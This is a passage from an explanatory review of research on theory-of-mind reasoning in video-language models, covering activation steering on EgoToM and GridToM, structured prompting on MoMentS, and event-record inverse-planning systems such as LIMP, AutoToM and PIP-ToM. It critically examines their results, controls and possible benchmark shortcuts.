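T is the information entering a layer and T′ is what leaves the attention step. Aₕ is the output of head h, Wₕ is the matrix that converts that output back to the model's usual format, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a head outputs (0.3, 0.3) and its correction is (0.5, −0.2), then with α = 1 the corrected output is (0.8, 0.1).

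The model's own weights stay fixed, and the project page calls the method "training-free", but the classifiers and small networks train on labelled answers for a little over an hour. They can therefore pick up patterns in those answers, as a fine-tuned model can.

### Results on EgoToM

Liu and colleagues used 30% of the EgoToM questions for calibration, or about 100 of each kind, and tested on the other 70%. The table gives the results for two models with about 7 billion parameters:

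| Correction | LLaVA-Next-Video: goals | Beliefs | Next actions | Qwen2.5-VL: goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% | 86.9% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Visual vector only | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% | 88.9% | 35.6% | 33.2% |
| Answer vector only | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 88.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Both vectors | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% | 88.9% | 42.0% | 37.6% |
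| Random vector | 62.1% | 39.2% | 25.4% | 87.1% | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| Both vectors subtracted | 50.6% | 20.6% | 10.1% | 60.3% | 24.3% | 14.3% |

If the scores before and after the change are treated as independent, LLaVA's 13-point gain on goals is about three times its standard error, while its gains on beliefs and next actions are only about 1.4 times theirs. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. LLaVA's final score on next actions is still close to the 25% expected from guessing.

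The gains are more convincing for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the supplement, its score rises from 43.6% to 59.8% on beliefs and from 37.1% to 57.3% on next actions, gains of about 3.6 and 4.6 standard errors. Random vectors made little difference to any of the three models, even though Liu and colleagues reported the best result they got with them. Disturbing the heads is therefore not enough to raise scores, and the learned vectors must contain something related to the right answers.

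These controls don't show whether VisionToM learned to interpret the video or to recognise how right answers are worded. A random vector contains no information about that wording, so it would fail in either case. Subtracting a learned preference for certain wording would also lower the score.

### What the answer vector may have learned

For LLaVA, the answer vector alone produces the whole gain on beliefs and all but 0.7 points of the gain on next actions. For the 7B version of Qwen, adding the visual vector raises the gain by 1.4 points on beliefs and 0.1 points on next actions. The improvement on these questions therefore comes almost entirely from contrasting right and wrong answers to the same video.

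EgoToM's right answers fit the video better than its wrong ones, but may also differ in style. Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the two kinds of answer with different instructions, and it later simplified only the wrong actions. The length filter removed a question only if the right answer was more than 1.4 times as long as every wrong one, or if every wrong one was more than 1.4 times as long as the right one. The models that screened the questions had not been trained on EgoToM's options, so they could have missed patterns that a classifier would learn from labelled examples.

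The right answers may also resemble one another. Each question concerns a moment when the person is about to do something else, so the right belief may often be that the work is unfinished. In an example from Li and colleagues' guidelines for human checkers, the right belief is that food needs more cooking and a wrong one is that it is ready. Three of the six corrected answers that Liu and colleagues print describe the work as incomplete. A model could therefore score higher by choosing such answers more often, without attending more closely to the video.

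EgoToM's screening left another possible shortcut, because the option that seems most plausible without the video is usually wrong. GPT-4-Turbo gets only about 6% of the remaining action questions right without context. Ruling out its choice and guessing among the other three options would score about 31%, slightly more than LLaVA with both vectors. LLaVA may find different options plausible, so it could not follow this rule perfectly. But learning to avoid the obvious option might explain a small gain on next actions, though not the 57.3% that the 72B model reached.

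The most informative control would be to calibrate the answer vector with each set of right and wrong answers paired with an unrelated video. The right and wrong answers would still differ in wording and typical content, but the right answer would no longer fit the video. If this vector raised scores as much as the original, the original probably does not encode whether an answer matches what happens on screen.

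Running the corrected model without the video would be another useful check. Liu and colleagues list no-context scores for several other models, but not for LLaVA-Next-Video or Qwen2.5-VL, with or without the correction.

As with ToMLoc, control questions about objects would help show whether the gain is specific to mental states. Sahin and colleagues used photograph stories for the same purpose in written tests.

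### The contribution of the visual vector

The visual vector helps more in the 72B model than in the smaller models. With the answer vector alone, the 72B model scores 50.9% on beliefs and 49.2% on next actions. Adding the visual vector raises these scores by 8.9 and 8.1 points.

This vector may not simply make the model pay more attention to the video. The pixel changes are designed to move the model away from the right answer, so the difference between clean and disturbed video also reflects whether the model favours or rejects that answer. Calculating the disturbance without using the right answer would help separate attention to the video from preference for that answer.

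Liu and colleagues also tried random noise in place of the calculated changes. With noise, LLaVA scored 70.4% on goals, 39.2% on beliefs and 24.9% on next actions. They compare these scores with those for the full method and conclude that the calculated changes provide better guidance. But the answer vector alone gave 45.3% on beliefs. If the noise experiment included that vector, the noise-based visual vector must have cancelled almost all of its benefit. If it did not, the fair comparison is with the visual vector alone (73.2%, 39.2% and 25.3%), and the advantage of the calculated changes is small.

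### Open-ended answers and a second dataset

Liu and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, where the wording of options cannot help. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, judged whether each answer was both true and informative. On this measure, both 7B models improved on every kind of question:

| Model | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 8.5% → 27.2% | 19.2% → 30.8% | 14.4% → 25.8% |
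| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.4% → 35.4% | 23.7% → 27.9% | 18.6% → 22.7% |

Qwen's large gain on goals comes mainly from more informative answers. The share of its answers judged informative rose from 14.2% to 45.9%, while the share judged true rose only from 76.1% to 78.2%. LLaVA's answers were nearly all informative before the correction, so its gains reflect greater accuracy. In one example, LLaVA first answered that a person painting playground equipment wanted to become a professional photographer, perhaps because the question calls the camera wearer a photographer. With the correction, it answered that the person wanted to finish painting.

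This is fairly good evidence that the wording of the options does not alone explain the gains. It does not rule out learned habits about content. The judges compared the answers with reference facts, so a model that more often said the work was unfinished could score higher in both formats.

The supplement also reports a test on MMToM-QA, whose videos and answer key come from a household simulator. Using video alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 38.2% to 60.5% with vectors learned on EgoToM. Vectors learned on MMToM-QA's training data raised its accuracy to 66.3%. Patterns in GPT-4-Turbo's phrasing are unlikely to help on this dataset, so Liu and colleagues reasonably count the gain from the EgoToM vectors as evidence of transfer.

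Guessing on MMToM-QA would give 50%. The unmodified model scored below that, so it must have favoured wrong answers or often failed to give a usable one. More than half of the 22-point gain only brings the model up to chance. The remaining 10.5 points put it about five standard errors above chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

A tendency to choose the same answer might still explain much of the result on beliefs. MMToM-QA has three types of belief question, with 100 questions each, and for two types the right answer is that the character thinks the object is in the container. A model that always chose this answer would score 67%. Qwen scored 64.3% with the transferred vectors, so separate scores for each type would be more informative than the average. On goals, it scored 56.7%, about 2.3 standard errors above guessing.

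A text-only experiment has a similar problem. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used a correction vector to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on 1,000 written belief scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%. Li and colleagues put chance level at 50% for belief questions in the same collection, so the corrected model may still have done no better than guessing. Chulo and Joshi also found more emotion-related internal activity after the correction, and concluded that emotional understanding drives the gain. They could test this by changing only that activity and seeing whether accuracy still rises.

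### The earlier correction on GridToM

Many of the same researchers had tried a simpler correction in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* in 2025. They trained classifiers to distinguish answers that fit what a character could perceive from answers that did not. They then shifted the output of selected heads in the direction of the classifier's weights θₕ, giving Aₕ + α × σₕ × θₕ, where σₕ measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction. They used 148 samples to develop the method and 500 to test it.

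A preference for well-worded options would not help on GridToM, because the two versions of each story share the same options but have different right answers. These are the first-order results before and after the correction:

| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video and text | 53.2% → 63.8% | 42.8% → 51.6% | 0.8% → 22.0% |
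| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6% → 60.4% | 97.0% → 97.4% | 23.6% → 31.2% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video only | 50.8% → 54.4% | 48.2% → 51.2% | 0.4% → 16.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2% → 53.8% | 48.6% → 52.2% | 5.2% → 18.6% |

LLaVA's rate of getting both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing separately on each version. Before the correction, LLaVA gave the same answer to both versions almost every time, so it got one right and one wrong. Any change that made its answers more varied would have raised this score. The gains in accuracy on each version separately are better evidence of improvement, because random variation would not push that accuracy above 50%.

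Those gains are small when the models have only the video. They range from 1.6 to 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 if the scores are treated as independent. The text in the combined condition states whether the character can see beyond the door, so the correction may mainly help models use that statement.

Qwen2-VL's scores with video and text are also inconsistent. If it got 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions right, it must have got both right for at least 57.8% of the pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. The columns may come from different settings, or one of the figures may be wrong.

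As a more demanding control than a random vector, the researchers also applied a direction based on the perspective of an observer who sees everything. It helped less than the direction based on the character's perspective. Both come from the same kind of stories, so this is some evidence that the character's perspective matters.

### Structured prompts on MoMentS

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, changed only the instructions. For MoMentS, the test based on short films, their CoCoT prompt asks the model to write three passages before answering:

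- **Perception:** what people visibly do, without attributing thoughts or emotions to them.
- **Situation:** what each character wants and can plausibly know.
- **Norm:** which option is most plausible, given social conventions and the information available to the character.

They compared this prompt with a direct question, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with a prompt that first lists the objects in the scene and their relationships. The last two are useful controls because they also make the model write more before it answers.

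| Model | Direct question | Step by step | Objects and relationships | CoCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.00% | 53.00% | 55.50% | 60.00% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.80% | 66.80% | 68.50% | 71.31% |
| GPT-4o | 70.68% | 68.12% | 70.79% | 72.26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.95% | 62.43% | 62.32% | 62.55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.75% | 61.35% | 62.00% | 62.95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.00% | 37.09% | 40.87% | 41.20% |

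Neither control prompt helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much, so extra writing alone does not explain its 5-point gain. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the list of objects and relationships produced 3.70 of the 6.51 points gained.

The benefit of CoCoT varies greatly between models. Park and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% on MoMentS, but the scores they list for 12 models average only 0.4 points higher with CoCoT than with a direct question, and five of the models scored lower. CoCoT's average advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning is larger, at 3.3 points, partly because step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' scores. On non-literal communication, for example, accuracy was 56.3% with a direct question, 46.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 59.3% with CoCoT.

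The experiment was also fairly small. Park and colleagues refer to 325 MoMentS samples, about a seventh of the full test. With 325 questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash's gain would be about 1.8 times its standard error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are more consistent with a test of 200 questions, and its gain would then be about equal to its standard error.

Park and colleagues removed stages from the prompt to see which ones mattered. GPT-4o scored 70.7% with a direct question, 68.5% with the perception stage alone, 66.4% with perception and situation, and 72.3% when the norm stage was added to both. They conclude that the stages work together. But only the norm stage includes the instruction to compare the options and reject any that require information the character lacks. This stage may be responsible for the whole gain, since they did not test it alone on MoMentS.

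The perception stage is not fully reliable either. In a check of 200 responses, an object detector confirmed only 72.5% of the concrete things that GPT-4o described in MoMentS frames, although the detector may have missed some that were there. Park and colleagues did not test the CoCoT prompt with the frames removed. Since small models can score above chance on MoMentS from the question and options alone, some of CoCoT's gain could come from comparing the options more carefully rather than from understanding the film better.

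## Systems that turn the video into a written record of events

Park and colleagues prompt a model to describe a scene and then interpret it in one response. Some of the highest scores on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, the two tests built with household simulators, come from systems that do these steps separately. They first convert the video and its accompanying text into an event record, a written list, in time order, of who did, saw and said what. They then answer the question from the record without going back to the frames.

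### One question through both stages

In one MuMA-ToM question, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there but doesn't find it. Assuming Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, is she trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him, or indifferent to his goal? The right answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

Shi and colleagues built a system for such questions called LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning). In the first stage, Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions and utterances in the video, and GPT-4o does the same for the text and merges the two lists. The record for this question would look roughly like this:

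1. Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine is.
2. Jessica answers that it is in the bedroom cabinet.
3. Kevin walks to the bedroom and opens the cabinet.
4. Kevin closes the cabinet without taking anything.

GPT-4o also uses the actions to infer where things were at the start. For example, Kevin took nothing, so the magazine was presumably not in the cabinet.

In the second stage, GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis about what Jessica believes, whether she wants to help, and what she thinks Kevin wants. It then estimates how probable each recorded action and utterance would be under each hypothesis. This is the inverse planning of the food-truck experiments, with speech added. If the three options are equally plausible beforehand, the calculation might run as follows, with illustrative probabilities:

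| | Helping | Hindering | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sending Kevin to the cabinet, knowing that the magazine is elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the option after her answer | 3% | 83% | 13% |

LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, but only 55.3% when Shi and colleagues removed the inverse planning. The method also needs a capable language model. When Llama 3.1 8B estimated the probabilities, LIMP scored 33.0%, no better than guessing, because the small model could not handle the concept of hindering someone.

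A mistake in the record can reverse the answer. In a similar question, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet for wine that isn't there. Gemini wrongly recorded him taking the wine. From that record, LIMP reasonably placed the wine in the cabinet and concluded that Sarah was helping.

GPT-4o can repair some other mistakes. When Gemini could not identify what a person had picked up, it wrote that they grabbed "some object", and GPT-4o inferred the object from the accompanying text. Filling such gaps raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. Much of the video record therefore depends on the text.

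### From BIP-ALM to PIP-ToM

LIMP grew out of BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), which Jin and colleagues introduced with MMToM-QA in 2024. BIP-ALM builds a three-dimensional map from each frame and lists the objects and their spatial relationships. GPT-4 converts the text into the same format, with statements such as In(apple, fridge). In one example, the video shows a woman near a microwave but not what is inside it, while the text mentions a cupcake in the microwave but not where she is standing. Only the combined record supports the prediction that she will probably open the microwave next if she is looking for a cupcake.

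A small language model, tuned on 1,000 simulated videos, then estimates how probable each action is. In another clip, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains no water glass. If she wants a glass, believing there is one inside makes this action 1.82 times as probable by the model's estimate, so BIP-ALM correctly concludes that she has a false belief. BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA. But it represents only one person's goals and beliefs about objects, and it scored 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, where guessing gives 33%. LIMP replaced the symbols with ordinary sentences, which removed the need for tuning, and it also represents helping, hindering and beliefs about another person's goal.

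In both systems, the designers decided in advance which mental states to consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had the system choose them for each question. AutoToM starts with the last event and the fewest mental states that could answer the question. It adds another mental state or an earlier event if this makes the answer sufficiently more certain. To compare possible models, it calculates:

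utility = −H − α × number of mental states

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. With two options, it is 0.69 when they are equally probable and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. The constant α sets the penalty for a more complicated model. In one written story, a monkey damages some roses while Kavya, a florist, isn't looking, and she then starts arranging them. AutoToM's initial model gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action to the model, since she probably wouldn't put the roses in a bouquet if she thought they were damaged.

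AutoToM also provides some evidence that earlier events matter. On average across five tests, three of them text-only, a version limited to the last event scored much lower than the full system. A version that always used every event was also less accurate than the full system, probably because it included irrelevant events. AutoToM has no method of its own for processing video and uses the records produced by the first stages of BIP-ALM and LIMP.

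Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept BIP-ALM's first stage and improved the probability estimates. Their scalable Bayesian planner uses Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model that would be expensive to tune. They tuned a small model instead and used the change in its estimates to steer the large one:

steered probability ∝ large model × (tuned small model ÷ untuned small model)

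If tuning doubles the probability the small model gives to a person opening a cabinet, the system doubles the large model's probability too, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This steering raised the score on MMToM-QA from 69.4% to 81.3%.

PIP-ToM, which Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) presented in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, keeps a separate record for each character. Jessica's would contain what she saw and said, and Kevin's would contain what he heard and found. Each entry includes its source, so the system records Jessica's remark as something she said and Kevin heard, not as a fact about where the magazine is.

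An entry can affect a hypothesis only if the relevant character had access to it, its source is suitable, and it bears on the mental state in question. PIP-ToM then adjusts the estimates of an underlying inverse-planning model:

new estimate = min(1, old estimate × factor)

The factor is above 1 for supporting evidence, below 1 for contradicting evidence, and 1 if the evidence is missing or unclear. For example, a factor of 0.08 reduces an estimate of 0.6 to 0.048.

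| System | Source of the event record | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | 3D maps of the frames, text parsed by GPT-4 | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| LIMP | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | First stages of BIP-ALM and LIMP | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | First stage of BIP-ALM | 81.3% | Competitive with LIMP |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | Same records as AutoToM | 95.00% | 92.56% |
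| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | Same type of record | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| People | None | 93.0% | 93.5% |

Liao and colleagues list a higher score for AutoToM on MMToM-QA, 83.0%, but PIP-ToM is still 12 points ahead. PIP-ToM also scores slightly above the average person on that test. However, on every question that Jin and colleagues sampled, most of the human participants chose the right answer, so a majority vote among them would have beaten PIP-ToM.

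The rules in PIP-ToM fit these tests closely. For social goals, its possible values are helping, hindering and indifference, the same three that MuMA-ToM uses. Liao and colleagues did not fit the factors to individual answers, but designers who know a test's question types can write rules that suit them. Liao and colleagues also tried answering questions by matching evidence to the options, without inverse planning. This method applied to 290 of the 300 belief questions in MMToM-QA and got all 290 right, so simple rules can evidently solve most of these questions once the events are in writing. They acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may require new rules, so a test with unfamiliar question types would better measure how general PIP-ToM is.

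### Changing the facts independently

Liao and colleagues also built a test that is much harder to pass with a shortcut. They adapted 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM, a collection of written stories about people who move objects and come and go. In each scenario, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places. They varied the new place and whether the character sees the move, which gives four versions. With Sally, Anne and the marble, the right answers about Sally's belief would be:

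| | Anne moves the marble to the box | Anne moves the marble to a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Sally sees the move | Box | Drawer |
| Sally doesn't see the move | Basket | Basket |

The background events, the wording of the questions and the order of the options stay the same across the four versions. Each version has one question about where the object is and one about where the character thinks it is, for a total of 400 questions. All the systems used GPT-4o and received the same written events:

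| Correct answers | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | PIP-ToM without separate records | PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| What the character believes | 57% | 57.5% | 61% | 98.5% |
| Beliefs in both versions with an unseen move | 32% | 40% | 12% | 98% |
| Beliefs in both versions with a seen move | 42% | 34% | 100% | 98% |
| Beliefs when the same move is seen and unseen | 24% | 32% | 22% | 97% |
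| Beliefs in all four versions | 6% | 18% | 12% | 96% |

When a character had not seen an object move, storing each character's perspective separately raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%, while accuracy about the object's location stayed at 100%. When the character had seen the move, belief accuracy was 100% without separate records and 98% with them. Without separate records, all 78 wrong answers about unseen moves gave the object's true location, because the system wrongly attributed knowledge of that location to the character.

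This is stronger evidence than an average benchmark score. A system that always gave the object's true location, or always gave its original location, would get half of the belief questions right but would never get all four versions of a scenario right. GPT-4o and AutoToM average about 57%, not far above the 50% that either rule would achieve. As with GridToM's paired stories, patterns in the wording can't help a system find the answers. The location questions rule out the possibility that a system simply lost track of the object. Removing one component of PIP-ToM and keeping the rest shows what that component contributes, a control that the ToMLoc experiment lacked.

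The 22% understates GPT-4o's own ability. GPT-4o alone got both unseen moves right in 32% of the scenarios, so its accuracy on those questions must have been at least 32%. Without separate records, PIP-ToM's other rules probably pushed the model towards the true location. The rise from 6% to 96% on all four versions better measures what the whole system adds to GPT-4o. Newer models may need less help, since GPT-5.4 scored 87% without PIP-ToM on 200 of Hi-ToM's own questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

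The test also starts from event records rather than raw video. PIP-ToM receives information about who had access to each event and follows an explicit rule for leaving out what a character missed. The result shows that the rule works when this information is correct. If a system working from film missed Sally's departure, it would add the move to her record and probably give the wrong answer. Filming the four versions of each scenario would test the recording of events and the rule together.

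### What the scores show about video

On these benchmarks, reasoning limited GPT-4o more than perception did. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same records as AutoToM, the model alone scored 44.0% on MMToM-QA and 63.6% on MuMA-ToM. PIP-ToM, which also used GPT-4o, scored 51 points higher on MMToM-QA and 29 higher on MuMA-ToM.

In one type of MMToM-QA question, a person opens a container, sees an object inside and closes it without taking the object. The natural conclusion is that they want something else. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, answered only 2.7% of these questions correctly on its own, which suggests that it took the object in the container to be the person's goal. With PIP-ToM, it answered 98.7% correctly. These are only 75 of the 600 questions, but they account for 12 of the 19 points that PIP-ToM added to Gemini's overall score.

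These results don't show that perception is solved. BIP-ALM scored only 61.2% from video alone, compared with 68.9% for people, and Liao and colleagues report no video-only score for PIP-ToM. According to their supplement, the records draw on any "benchmark-provided visual actions, state sequences, or action lists", so some of the information may come from the simulator's files rather than the pixels. They also acknowledge that they have not tested how robust PIP-ToM is to mistakes in the record. Researchers could measure the effect of perception errors by comparing PIP-ToM's accuracy on the simulator's true list of events with its accuracy on a list extracted only from the frames.

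None of these systems has a reported result on footage of real people. Jin and colleagues had people steer the character through new apartments, but the apartments were still simulated. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested their planner in five "unseen scenarios", including fairy tales and outer space, and it scored about 80%. They created the scenarios by renaming rooms and objects, so that a microwave became a heating stone and a remote control became a magic wand, which tests whether the planner can handle unfamiliar words but not whether it can interpret unfamiliar scenes.

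Real footage would also make it harder to decide what each character knows. PIP-ToM's prompt for questions about what one person thinks another believes assumes that people can observe everything in their location, even objects inside containers. That suits Hi-ToM's stories, but real people may miss things around them, for example while looking at their phones. Models did better with EgoToM's written narration, which gives some reason for optimism, but people wrote that narration, so they had already done the hardest part of the first stage.

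A high score from an event record can be evidence of video understanding if the system extracted the record from the frames. If the information came from accompanying text or the simulator's files, the score measures only reasoning about minds. On MMToM-QA, the scalable Bayesian planner scored 77.8% from text alone and 81.3% with video (82.0% if calculated the same way as the text-only score). Video added about 4 points for the planner, compared with 10.5 for people.

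MuMA-ToM is better suited to testing the use of video, because Shi and colleagues put some of the information only in the video and some only in the text. Even there, researchers need to score the accuracy of the written record separately from the answers. Shi and colleagues report a record accuracy of 86.6% for LIMP.

### The case for abstraction

Jin and colleagues regard a shared format for video and text as a legitimate approach to the problem. They argue that theory of mind is more than understanding either medium. People have a causal model of how goals and beliefs lead to actions, and they can apply it to information from any source. Someone who reads a novel and someone who watches the film can both work out that a character has been deceived. On this view, a system that converts both media into the same description and then reasons about it works much as people do.

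The human results on MMToM-QA support the idea that people's reasoning about minds is not tied to one medium. On questions about a container that the character had passed some time earlier, people scored 81.3% from text alone, 86.4% from video alone and 100% with both, so they evidently combined what they had read with what they had seen. The scores don't show that people converted this information into anything like a list of events.

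The argument is most convincing when someone can describe the events without interpreting them. "She opened the cabinet and closed it" does not reveal what she wanted. For the Harry Potter scene in Social-IQ 2.0, a system would have to write either that the father scolds the boys, which leaves out the pretence, or that he pretends to scold them, which gives away most of the answer. In scenes like this, the system has to do some of the reasoning about minds while writing the record, and none of these five systems uses inverse planning at that stage.
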